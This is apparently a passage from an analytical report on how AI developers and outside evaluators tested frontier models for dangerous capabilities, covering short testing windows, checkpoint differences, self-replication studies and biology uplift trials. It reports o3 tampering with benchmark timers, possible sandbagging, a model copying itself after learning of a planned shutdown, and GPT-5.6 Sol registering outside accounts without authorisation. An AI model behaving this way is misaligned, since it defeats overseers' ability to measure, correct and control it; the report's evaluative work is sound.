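A bigger weakness is the comparison with o3, because OpenAI had never published its criterion for rating that model below High. If o3 was closer to the threshold than OpenAI believed, a score below o3's is less reassuring. METR asked for clear criteria and classed the request as urgent. OpenAI first replied that it made such decisions through a holistic process, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds or the reasons for them. Outsiders could see that OpenAI had tried hard to raise the model's score, but they could not tell how much higher it would have had to be for a High rating.

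## How long evaluators had and which version they tested

Better elicitation takes time, but outside testers often have only days or weeks before a release. They may also receive an unfinished model or be unable to see its reasoning. Critics of several releases have argued that developers could not know whether a model had crossed a threshold under these conditions.

### From months to days

In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week. According to the article, some members of the safety team felt pressured to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new safety framework. The company invited staff to a launch party before the tests had begun, and one person familiar with the matter said, "We basically failed at the process."

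A member of the team that ran the tests told the *Post* that the timing had been "squeezed" but that a week was enough to complete them. The team had rehearsed and had human evaluators ready in several cities. It had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

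The fallback plan is a fairly good answer, because it let OpenAI act on a bad result without missing its launch date. But it would have worked only if a week was long enough to notice the problem. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also had to consider the results, and the team had warned the group that time would be short. The story is better evidence about OpenAI's process than about the model, because the employees who objected expected GPT-4o to pass and the *Post* did not report any danger that the tests had missed.

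The week also covered only the tests under the framework. OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card* says that more than 100 outside red teamers, people who probe a model for harmful behaviour, worked with various versions from early March to late June. Some of that work came after the launch, too late to affect the decision to release the model.

By April 2025, short testing windows seemed to have become normal. Cristina Criddle of the *Financial Times* spoke to eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, in an article reproduced in *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025). She reported that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models, and that some testers had less than a week for o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. Consistent with this, METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 only a week before the model's release in February 2025.

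OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Automation is a good reason to spend less time on existing tests, but it helps much less with finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the work. The article doesn't describe these capabilities, so their severity is unclear, but testers with only a week would probably have missed them unless an existing test covered them.

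Some behaviour also appears only when a model works for a long time. In 2026, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of whether a model behaves as intended, and carried it out on Claude Mythos Preview before using that model more widely inside the company. A 24-hour review cannot follow a three-day task to completion, however many staff take part. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviours emerged only after the review, in monitored internal use.

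### METR's windows on o3 and Mythos Preview

METR spent 15 days evaluating earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini, according to OpenAI's summary of its report. It estimated that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about an hour and a half, a length METR calls the model's 50% time horizon. METR did not think the results indicated that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks.

But METR also caught o3 cheating in about 1% of its attempts. On one RE-Bench task, which asks the model to make a program run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by altering the timer. This raised the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides how capable it is. METR noticed no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but a model could sandbag without leaving any sign there. More days with the same access would not have helped much, because METR needed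 to see the model's internal reasoning. The short window was only one of its problems, and perhaps not the most important.

METR evaluated an early version of Mythos Preview during a limited window in March 2026, before Anthropic announced the model in April. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

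The top of this interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculated from METR's data that the length of software tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.2 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). At that rate, the interval covers about 11 months of progress. This conversion is rough because AISI's figure is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

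Whether such a wide interval matters depends on where the threshold is. OpenAI never said how long a model must work independently to have long-range autonomy, the condition at issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. If a developer defined it as a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, METR's estimate of 16 hours would suggest that Mythos Preview was below the threshold. But 40 hours is well inside the interval, so the evidence could not show whether the model had crossed it. If the threshold were 4 hours, the whole interval would be above it and its width would not matter.

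The interval is so wide mainly because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. If a model solved three of those five, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be from about 15% to 95%. METR's *February 2026 progress report* had already noted that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people 8 hours or less. More time would have helped METR try better tools, but an estimate based on the same five tasks would still have been very uncertain.

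AISI had a similar problem with its cybersecurity tasks. Only six took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a tight limit on computation. This shows that the model can do at least that much. To show that a model is below a threshold, however, a developer needs an upper limit on its ability, which these tests could no longer provide.

METR also runs longer risk assessments, including one from February to March 2026 and another from August to October. These give its staff more time than they had with o3, but the staff still need harder tasks.

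### How a model changes between checkpoints

A developer trains a base model, usually on a very large amount of text, and then gives it further training, called post-training, to make it better at following instructions, reasoning, using tools and refusing harmful requests. Two late checkpoints from the same base model can therefore score differently on tests of dangerous capabilities. Training in reasoning may raise a score, while training to refuse may lower it. Better instruction-following can also raise a score without teaching the model anything about weapons or hacking, because the model stops failing for trivial reasons.

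The change can be large enough to matter, as with the 6 to 8 points that o1-preview gained on ProtocolQA late in its training.

OpenAI based its risk ratings for the full o1, released in December 2024, on tests of a near-final checkpoint. The outside red teamers also used that version. OpenAI described the later changes in the system card as "incremental post-training improvements" to how well the model followed formats and instructions. The company judged that the earlier results still applied because the base model was the same.

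Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that o1 often scored below o1-preview on OpenAI's tests. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the released model was better than the one tested, and that the tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, not to show off its abilities. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz found this unacceptable. He was right about the tests behind the risk ratings, but he somewhat overstated the mismatch, since the system card lists the released version as the one used for the tests of harmful requests.

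Roon's explanation makes the problem worse. To certify that a model is not dangerous, a developer needs to know the most it can do, and testing a weaker version underestimates that.

OpenAI's argument is reasonable for multiple-choice questions about biology, where better formatting should add little. It is less convincing for tasks that require tools. METR estimated that around 70% of the failures it observed in o1 were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. Better instruction-following could fix many of these. OpenAI rated o1 low for cybersecurity and autonomy. Mowshowitz thought it might well belong at medium in more areas, but he would have been surprised if it was high. Since only a high rating would have prevented the release, the version mismatch probably did not change OpenAI's decision.

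OpenAI did more retesting on its next models. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* reports that the red teaming and two persuasion studies with human participants used a near-final checkpoint, and all other evaluations used the final model. For o3, OpenAI ran tests throughout training and a final round of automated tests on the versions it was considering for launch.

The *Financial Times* nonetheless quoted a former member of OpenAI's technical staff who called it "bad practice" to release a model different from the one tested. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched. Outsiders cannot check that claim, and Roon had said something rather different about o1. The last round of tests on o3 is a better answer to the criticism, because it could reveal a difference between versions. However, it covered only tests that a computer can run and grade, and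 METR had done its 15 days of work on earlier checkpoints.

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outside groups secure access to early checkpoints of GPT-5. If they had to wait for the final version, they would have less time to test before the release. One compromise is to do the slow work on an early version and then repeat the most important tests on the final one.

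### The two versions of Mythos Preview

AISI's tests of Mythos Preview show how much a late change can matter. AISI used two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The Last Ones imitates a corporate network and would take a person an estimated 20 hours to complete. Cooling Tower focuses on the systems that control industrial equipment.

| Version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
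|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Never completed |
| Newer checkpoint | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

With ten attempts, the rise from three completions to six could be luck. The Cooling Tower result matters more, because a developer that had cited the earlier failure as evidence of safety would have been wrong about the newer version. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had warned against drawing strong conclusions from that failure, because the model got stuck on the range's ordinary computer systems before it could attack the industrial ones.

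The existence of two versions also confused the public argument over whether Mythos Preview was a large advance. Some sceptics noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that this was true of the early checkpoint but not of the stronger version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April. It estimated that the April version was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity skill (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Several tests in early comparisons were also close to saturation, which hid part of the difference.

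AISI called the model just "Mythos Preview" in its first account and mentioned a newer checkpoint only in its second. Epoch AI then labelled the results "early" and "April" so that it could compare them properly. Labelling each score with the exact version tested would have prevented much of the confusion.

A model can also change after its release while keeping the same name. When OpenAI compared o3 with models already on sale, it used their latest versions and warned that the scores might differ slightly from those published at launch. When OpenAI's system cards gave different scores for the same model, Epoch AI's rule was to use the most recent one. That is sensible for tracking current ability, but someone checking an old determination needs the score of the version that OpenAI released at the time.

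### What different kinds of access allow a tester to conclude

| Access | If the model succeeds | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Near-final version | The released version can probably do it too | The released version might still succeed |
| Final version | Customers are getting a model with this ability | This is direct evidence about the released model, provided elicitation was good |
| Safeguards on | An ordinary user may be able to get the same help | The model may be unable to help, or may only have refused |
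| Safeguards off | The model has the ability, but safeguards may stop users from reaching it | The model probably lacks the ability, if the tester tried hard enough |
| Outputs only | The model can do the task, unless it cheated without the tester noticing | The model may be unable to do the task, or may be hiding its ability |
| Visible reasoning as well | The tester has a better chance of spotting cheating | The tester can look for signs that the model failed on purpose |

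Evaluators can often measure a capability best on a version of the model that customers never use. On OpenAI's long questions about biological threats, the versions of o3 it was considering for launch consistently refused to help with operational planning, so their answers gave evidence about the safeguards but little about o3's underlying capability.

OpenAI (2026) made the same distinction, writing that tests with lowered safeguards measure a model's underlying capability, not how it ordinarily behaves. In July 2026, AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with the filters for hacking requests switched off. This made the test more like a real attack but also riskier. While trying to complete the exercise, the model registered accounts with real outside services without AISI's authorisation.

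METR's work on GPT-5 differed clearly from its work on o3 a few months earlier because of its access to reasoning. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025*, this review revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading.

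METR could therefore draw a stronger conclusion about GPT-5 than about o3, but it had to trust OpenAI's answers. It also had to assume that the written reasoning reflected what the model was really doing, which OpenAI had called "an open research question" in its system card for o1.

### When poor conditions undermine a determination

Limited testing time or an older model version weakens a finding of safety more than a finding of danger. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had already completed a full simulated attack, so testers didn't need the final version to show that the model could do this. A finding of safety depends on what testers did not see, and they are more likely to miss something when they have little time or an older version.

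Testing an old checkpoint matters most when the score is close to the cut-off. The hypothetical model Heron scored 46 on a test with a cut-off of 50. If that score came from a near-final checkpoint and the final version improved by as much as o1-preview did, the final version would score 52 to 54, and the developer would have to repeat the test. If Heron had scored 15, the same improvement would leave it far below the cut-off, and the old checkpoint would add little uncertainty.

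It also matters whether the later training affected the skill being tested. A developer that has only changed the model's tone can reasonably keep the old hacking scores, but one that has taught the model to use tools more reliably should run the hacking tests again.

A short testing window matters mainly if it leaves testers too little time to gather the evidence that the determination depends on. If, as OpenAI says, a week was enough to finish the planned tests of GPT-4o, the hurry mostly increased the risk of missing something unexpected. OpenAI released o1-preview before finishing its test in a real laboratory, which was more serious because the model's rating depended on a claim about laboratory skills.

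Testing time and model version may have mattered most for o3, which OpenAI thought was close to the High threshold in biology. The final automated tests make it unlikely that a large late improvement went unnoticed. But a smaller improvement, or a few more weeks of probing by biologists, could plausibly have changed OpenAI's conclusion about whether o3 crossed the threshold. Only a much more surprising result would have moved o1's cybersecurity rating from low to high.

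## Outside studies that reached a different verdict

Some researchers went beyond the developers' tests and studied the dangers directly, with mixed results. A team in Shanghai reported that fairly weak models could copy themselves, while OpenAI and Google saw little risk of this. Two researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, argued that models on sale without special protections could already guide someone towards a biological weapon. But when 153 novices tried real laboratory work, those who could use the best models of mid-2025 did little better than those with only the internet.

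### Models that copied themselves

A model that could copy itself to other computers might be very hard to switch off. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University noted that OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of this risk for o1 and Gemini 1.0. They then tested two weaker models that anyone could download, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B.

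The researchers counted a trial as a success if a running AI system created a second one that had the same functions, worked separately from the first and stayed running. They told each system to replicate itself, gave it no further help, and repeated the experiment ten times. Qwen succeeded nine times and Llama five times, and neither model refused. In three trials, Llama did not identify what a working copy would need.

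Ten trials give only a rough success rate, between about 55% and 100% for Qwen and between 19% and 81% for Llama. This imprecision hardly matters, because a few clear successes show that a model can do the task.

A larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* by Pan, Dai and colleagues, followed in March 2025. It tested 32 downloadable models, and 11 of them replicated themselves at least once in ten trials. The smallest of these 11 had about 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. More capable models generally succeeded more often.

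Pan and colleagues suspected that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and METR had not drawn out everything their models could do, but could not confirm this because the earlier testers had published too little about their scaffolds. The Fudan team could have checked fairly directly. OpenAI had asked its model to set up Mistral-7B, a small open model, and the team could have given a commercial model the same task in the Fudan scaffold. It tested only open models because it reasoned that a closed model cannot copy weights it cannot access. Poor elicitation is therefore a plausible explanation for the companies' low scores, but the Fudan studies don't establish it.

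### From a copy to survival in the world

One objection is that the Fudan systems copied files on a machine that people had prepared for them. The machine already had the model's weights and suitable hardware, and nobody was trying to stop the process. Outside a laboratory, a model would have to buy or steal computing power, get past identity checks and keep running after someone noticed it. A closed model would also have to obtain its own weights. An extra copy of Llama adds little danger by itself, since anyone can already download one.

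The companies' tests covered more of the steps in acquiring resources. OpenAI's tasks involved a Bitcoin wallet, and Google DeepMind's involved a commercial cloud account. In its second study, the Fudan team used a local imitation of a cloud service and supplied the login details. Both sides could be right, because o1 might fail to acquire a computer while a weaker model copies itself onto one it was given.

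The Fudan task was harder in one respect, because its copies had the same abilities as the original and could replicate again, whereas a freshly installed Mistral-7B could not. When the researchers in the first study asked a system to pass the instruction on to its copy, the replication continued.

Their reports of models avoiding shutdown call for more caution. In the 2024 study, the system copied itself because the researchers had arranged for it to receive an instruction to do so when someone tried to shut it down. The 2025 study describes cases in which a system learned of a planned shutdown while doing unrelated work and copied itself without an explicit instruction. This is more worrying, though it happened in a scenario designed to look for such behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that there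 was not yet evidence of models attempting to self-replicate spontaneously.

AISI also measures the skills separately. Its RepliBench has 20 evaluations. The report tracks 11 of them, which cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it and keeping access to it. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

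The top models in AISI's tests were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. In Fudan's trials, Qwen copied itself nine times out of ten. The most likely explanation for the difference is that AISI's copying tasks are harder, so claims about "self-replication" depend heavily on the test set-up.

An average of 60% also overstates how close a model is to completing the whole process. If a model had a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would get through all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). A very low score at one stage would bring the overall chance close to zero. A real attempt would also have to go unnoticed, and AISI's tasks are simplified versions of the real ones. AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

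*SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, produced similar results. Eight leading models succeeded in 26 of 40 model-task combinations, but none got beyond level 2 on its scales.

AISI's latest figures in the report date from the third quarter of 2025, well before Claude Mythos Preview. According to a second-hand account on the blog Live in the Future, Palisade Research found in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts at a replication task, compared with about 6% for Opus 4, released a year earlier. Claude was setting up a copy of Qwen, not of itself, so the result is better evidence of its technical skill than of its ability to escape from Anthropic.

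The Fudan studies are good evidence that copying would not be much of an obstacle to a model that had everything else it needed, but much weaker evidence that any model had become able to spread uncontrollably. It is also unclear which of OpenAI's determinations such a result should now change, because self-replication is not one of the three areas with thresholds in its 2025 framework.

### The RAND argument that models were already dangerous

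In June 2025, Brent and McKelvey argued in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* that existing safety assessments underestimated the danger. They examined Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI and Anthropic had released their models in 2024, before either company had applied its stronger biological protections to any model.

Much of the disagreement concerns tacit knowledge, such as hands-on laboratory skills. OpenAI said in 2024 that o1-preview could not replace these skills. Brent and McKelvey used case studies to argue that the need for tacit knowledge was a weaker barrier than assessors assumed. They then identified "elements of success", the parts of weapons development that a model can describe in words, such as acquiring materials and carrying out technical procedures. They applied this framework to the three models and concluded that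 all three could accurately guide users through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

This is evidence about what models can write. A threshold about uplift also requires evidence that people can follow the instructions, and that they do better with them than with a search engine and published papers. Accurate instructions might help a novice a great deal, or they might mostly repeat what the novice could have found anyway. Brent and McKelvey's framework is better suited to finding gaps in a model's advice than to determining which of these is true.

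Brent and McKelvey nonetheless kept their conclusion in the final version, published that December, writing that models were "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". They called for benchmarks based on their framework but thought that better benchmarks might not be enough to avoid a catastrophe.

In 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues had read the evidence the opposite way in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed the available research, found much of it speculative or limited in its methods and transparency, and concluded that the literature did not suggest an immediate risk from current models. That is a fair summary of the studies, but their weaknesses also make them a poor basis for reassurance.

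SecureBio, the organisation behind several of the biology tests that developers use, later supported the RAND view of tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak argued that people use the term for skills of very different difficulty. They estimated that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a procedure reliably in weeks to months, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience.

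Jia and colleagues pointed out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that thousands of students, including some still at school, enter an international biological engineering competition each year. These figures show that basic skills are common, but the argument also requires that basic skills be enough to make a weapon, which the figures don't show. Jia and colleagues assert that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills, but this is hard to defend in public without explaining the route.

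### What the developers' biology tests measured

If laboratory skill is the main point of disagreement, a developer's tests should provide some evidence about it. Ho and Berg, whose analysis for Epoch AI supported Anthropic's precautions for Opus 4, looked at what eight developers had tested. They counted a test as a benchmark if it had fixed questions and answers and a computer could grade it. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

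The percentages come from small numbers, since Anthropic reported ten tests for Opus 4 and OpenAI four for o3 and o4-mini. They also don't measure quality, because a company could have a low share of benchmarks either by running excellent trials with people or by running other tests that it barely described. Ho and Berg found that most of the other tests were described in so little detail that readers had to take the results on trust.

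They thought that the benchmarks themselves varied a good deal:

| Benchmark | What it asks | Ho and Berg's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | How to solve practical problems in virology experiments, often with images | The most informative of the three, because it deliberately covers tacit knowledge |
| LAB-Bench | A broad range of questions about biology research, including ProtocolQA | General research skills, with fairly artificial questions |
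| WMDP | Multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge | Often closer to a science quiz than to a real task |

ProtocolQA, which featured heavily in the disputes over OpenAI's models, tests whether models can find errors deliberately added to published procedures. It is unclear how much this skill would help someone trying to make a weapon, because they could look up the correct procedure.

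Sceptics of biological risk from AI also stress that an attacker must acquire equipment and a place to work without attracting attention. The developers' tests barely covered this. Ho and Berg thought this objection and the one about manual skill both had some merit, but were unsure how much. Many people already have access to a laboratory, and expert virologists did not seem to regard manual skill as much more important than other obstacles.

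In SecureBio's *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) acknowledged that how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk "remains an open question", even though every leading developer had cited the organisation's tests.

Developers' tests have since become more varied. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes two tests in which OpenAI asked a model to predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments and to invent methods in computational biology. Sequitur Research, an outside group, measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out by itself. These tests are more demanding than multiple-choice questions, but they mostly measure what a model could do for a researcher or by itself. A high score would not show whether a beginner could use the model effectively.

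### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran the kind of physical laboratory trial that Ho and Berg had thought necessary. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. Luca Righetti, who had criticised OpenAI's tests of o1-preview, was a senior author. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the leading developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

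The participants were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models, which included o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series, ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. These were among the models whose ratings critics had disputed that spring.

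Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They had safety training but no technical instruction, and had to work out how to do each task and which materials to request. The five tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, a model of how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

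| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, participants with near-full attendance | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

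On the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, the group with models did very slightly worse. But only nine people in the trial completed the core sequence, so the result is compatible with anything from models reducing success by three quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

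The other results suggest a modest benefit. People with models grew cells successfully about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. The estimate of 1.42 for a typical task is more precise because it combines evidence from all the tasks, but the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval still includes the possibility of no benefit.

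In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site interpreted its findings as giving "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems about right. The upper limit of 2.62 is not comparable with the 2.8-fold uplift that Anthropic had considered acceptable in its own trial, because Anthropic was scoring written plans.

The trial's results could also overstate or understate the danger. Participants had a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to acquire, and they did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. But they could not study at home, had only eight weeks, and had less reason to persist than a determined attacker. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the results as a worst case.

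The trial supports OpenAI's decision that o3 was below High, but fairly weakly, because participants could switch freely between models and nobody can isolate o3's contribution. It also makes the RAND conclusion harder to accept in its strongest form, since very few novices completed the core tasks with help from models newer than those in the RAND paper. But Brent and McKelvey wrote about motivated users, some of whom would have more skill or time than these students.

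### The part played by bad advice

A later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks makes it less likely that hands-on skill is the real barrier, as the low success rates might suggest. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published the analysis, by SecureBio and RAND, in November 2026 as *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*

They looked at the DNA assembly task. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable method for joining them, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 participants who had models and requested materials, 56 appeared to have chosen correctly in the original analysis. But many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method.

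Only 29 of the 56 people had the right materials to succeed, and 12 of them did. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 41%, compared with about 21% in the original figures, which counted all 56. The 29 may have been better at laboratory work to begin with, so the others might not have done as well with the right materials. Still, many of the failures happened before manual skill mattered.

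This matters because a new model can correct bad advice much more easily than it can make up for a novice's poor manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and coped better with badly written questions. They expected that a new trial might show more uplift. That prediction is reasonable, but better answers to old questions don't show how a new group of novices would perform.

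AISI has reported more worrying findings. Novices who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus, compared with novices who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). In AISI's internal laboratory studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link between use and success in growing cells. AISI's laboratory results are hard to compare with the Active Site trial because AISI has given few details of its studies, and people who consult a model more may also try harder.

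### How expert scores and struggling novices fit together

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, another study from February 2026, tested novices on written and computer-based problems. Its researchers, from Scale AI and SecureBio, report that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose to roughly three and a half times the original level.

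On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Although models raised novices' scores slightly above the experts' average, similar help made no clear difference to whether novices could complete the core laboratory tasks.

These results do not conflict, because by the time a test question is written, an expert has already noticed that something is wrong, picked out the relevant details and described the problem in technical language. A novice looking at a dish of unhealthy cells may not know there is anything to ask about. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image. Some things are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual model.

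Novices are also worse than experts at recognising bad advice, and each mistake matters in laboratory work. Suppose a task requires ten decisions and Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, gives the right advice 90% of the time. A novice who always believes it has about a 35% chance of getting all ten right (0.9¹⁰). An expert who catches two thirds of the errors has about a 71% chance. Heron would score 90% on a test of those decisions whoever was using it. The novice must also carry out each step by hand, which lowers the odds further.

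Scale AI similarly concluded that a model's capability alone does not determine risk, and recommended longer, interactive tests with people instead of single questions.

### The evidence an uplift threshold needs

OpenAI's High threshold for biology and Anthropic's threshold for known weapons both concern how much a model helps a person with limited training. A developer deciding whether a model has crossed such a threshold should therefore give most weight to trials that compare what people achieve with the model to what similar people achieve without it. Benchmarks can still help rule out a crossing, since a very low score makes a trial unnecessary.

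This would not apply to every threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-funded team with recent PhDs, and a trial with undergraduates provides almost no evidence about such a team. The team could spot many of the errors that misled the novices, so high benchmark scores should worry a developer more for this threshold.

The time trials take is a larger obstacle than their cost. METR (2026) put the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of building a leading benchmark (an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench). But four people had to work on the trial for over a year. Testing another model requires a new trial with new participants, while an existing benchmark can test it within days. The Active Site results appeared six months after the experiment ended, by which time developers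 had released better models.

A developer could run a trial occasionally and use cheaper tests in between. For these tests, the reanalysis suggests finding the decisions where novices went wrong and checking whether each new model gives better advice about them. If it does, the reassurance from the last trial no longer holds, and the developer needs either a new trial or stronger protections.

Before running a trial, the developer would also have to say how much uplift counts as significant. Hong and colleagues note no consensus on this. Their best estimate of uplift for a typical task was 1.42, which a developer could call either meaningful or negligible. Without a figure fixed in advance, people could dispute the results of even a much larger trial, as they did the benchmark scores.

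## Models released without a published determination

Even a badly explained determination gives outsiders something to check, but several models were released without a published determination because the developer published its safety report weeks later or decided that the model did not need one.

### Late and missing reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google also told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental and would publish a card once the model was generally available. This is a weak reason for waiting, because the public could already use the model and the experimental label did not make it less capable.

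The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline from a group that campaigns to pause AI development, notes that the card did not mention outside testing. On 28 April, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them. By May, the card included the dangerous-capability results and conclusions that Stein-Perlman criticised a few weeks later.

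In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Their open letter (published by PauseAI, 2025) relied on promises Google made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Google had agreed to test models before deploying them, with independent evaluators "as appropriate", to be open about the process, and to disclose how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part.

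The lawmakers' case was strongest on the last promise. Google could have kept that promise in one sentence, even by saying that no government had been involved, but it refused to tell journalists whether Britain's AISI had tested the model. It later told *Time* that it had shared the model with the institute only after the 25 March release.

The complaint about lateness is weaker. The promises quoted in the letter set no deadline for a report, and in its timeline PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of the promise on testing. The letter also says the card came a month after release, when it came after about three weeks. Still, a report published after launch cannot help anyone who wants to object before people start using the model.

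OpenAI had done something similar that February, when it published the system card for Deep Research weeks after launching the product. In April, it released GPT-4.1 and told TechCrunch that there would be no separate system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". The following month, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that the model offered no new ways of interacting and was no more intelligent than o3. OpenAI also published some of GPT-4.1's results on a new web page, but these covered topics such as harmful content and factual errors, not risk thresholds.

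OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-4.1 is sensible in principle. If a developer has found that a stronger model is below a threshold, it does not need to repeat every test on a weaker one. But a model can be weaker overall but stronger at one dangerous task, so readers need at least a short comparison on the relevant tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 two days before o3, so at the time outsiders had no published determination for the stronger model either.

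xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card on 20 August, six weeks later. In the meantime, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI publicly, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had run tests of dangerous capabilities. Outsiders couldn't assess tests they had not seen. They also had no finished policy to compare Grok 4 with, since xAI's draft framework from February consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher.

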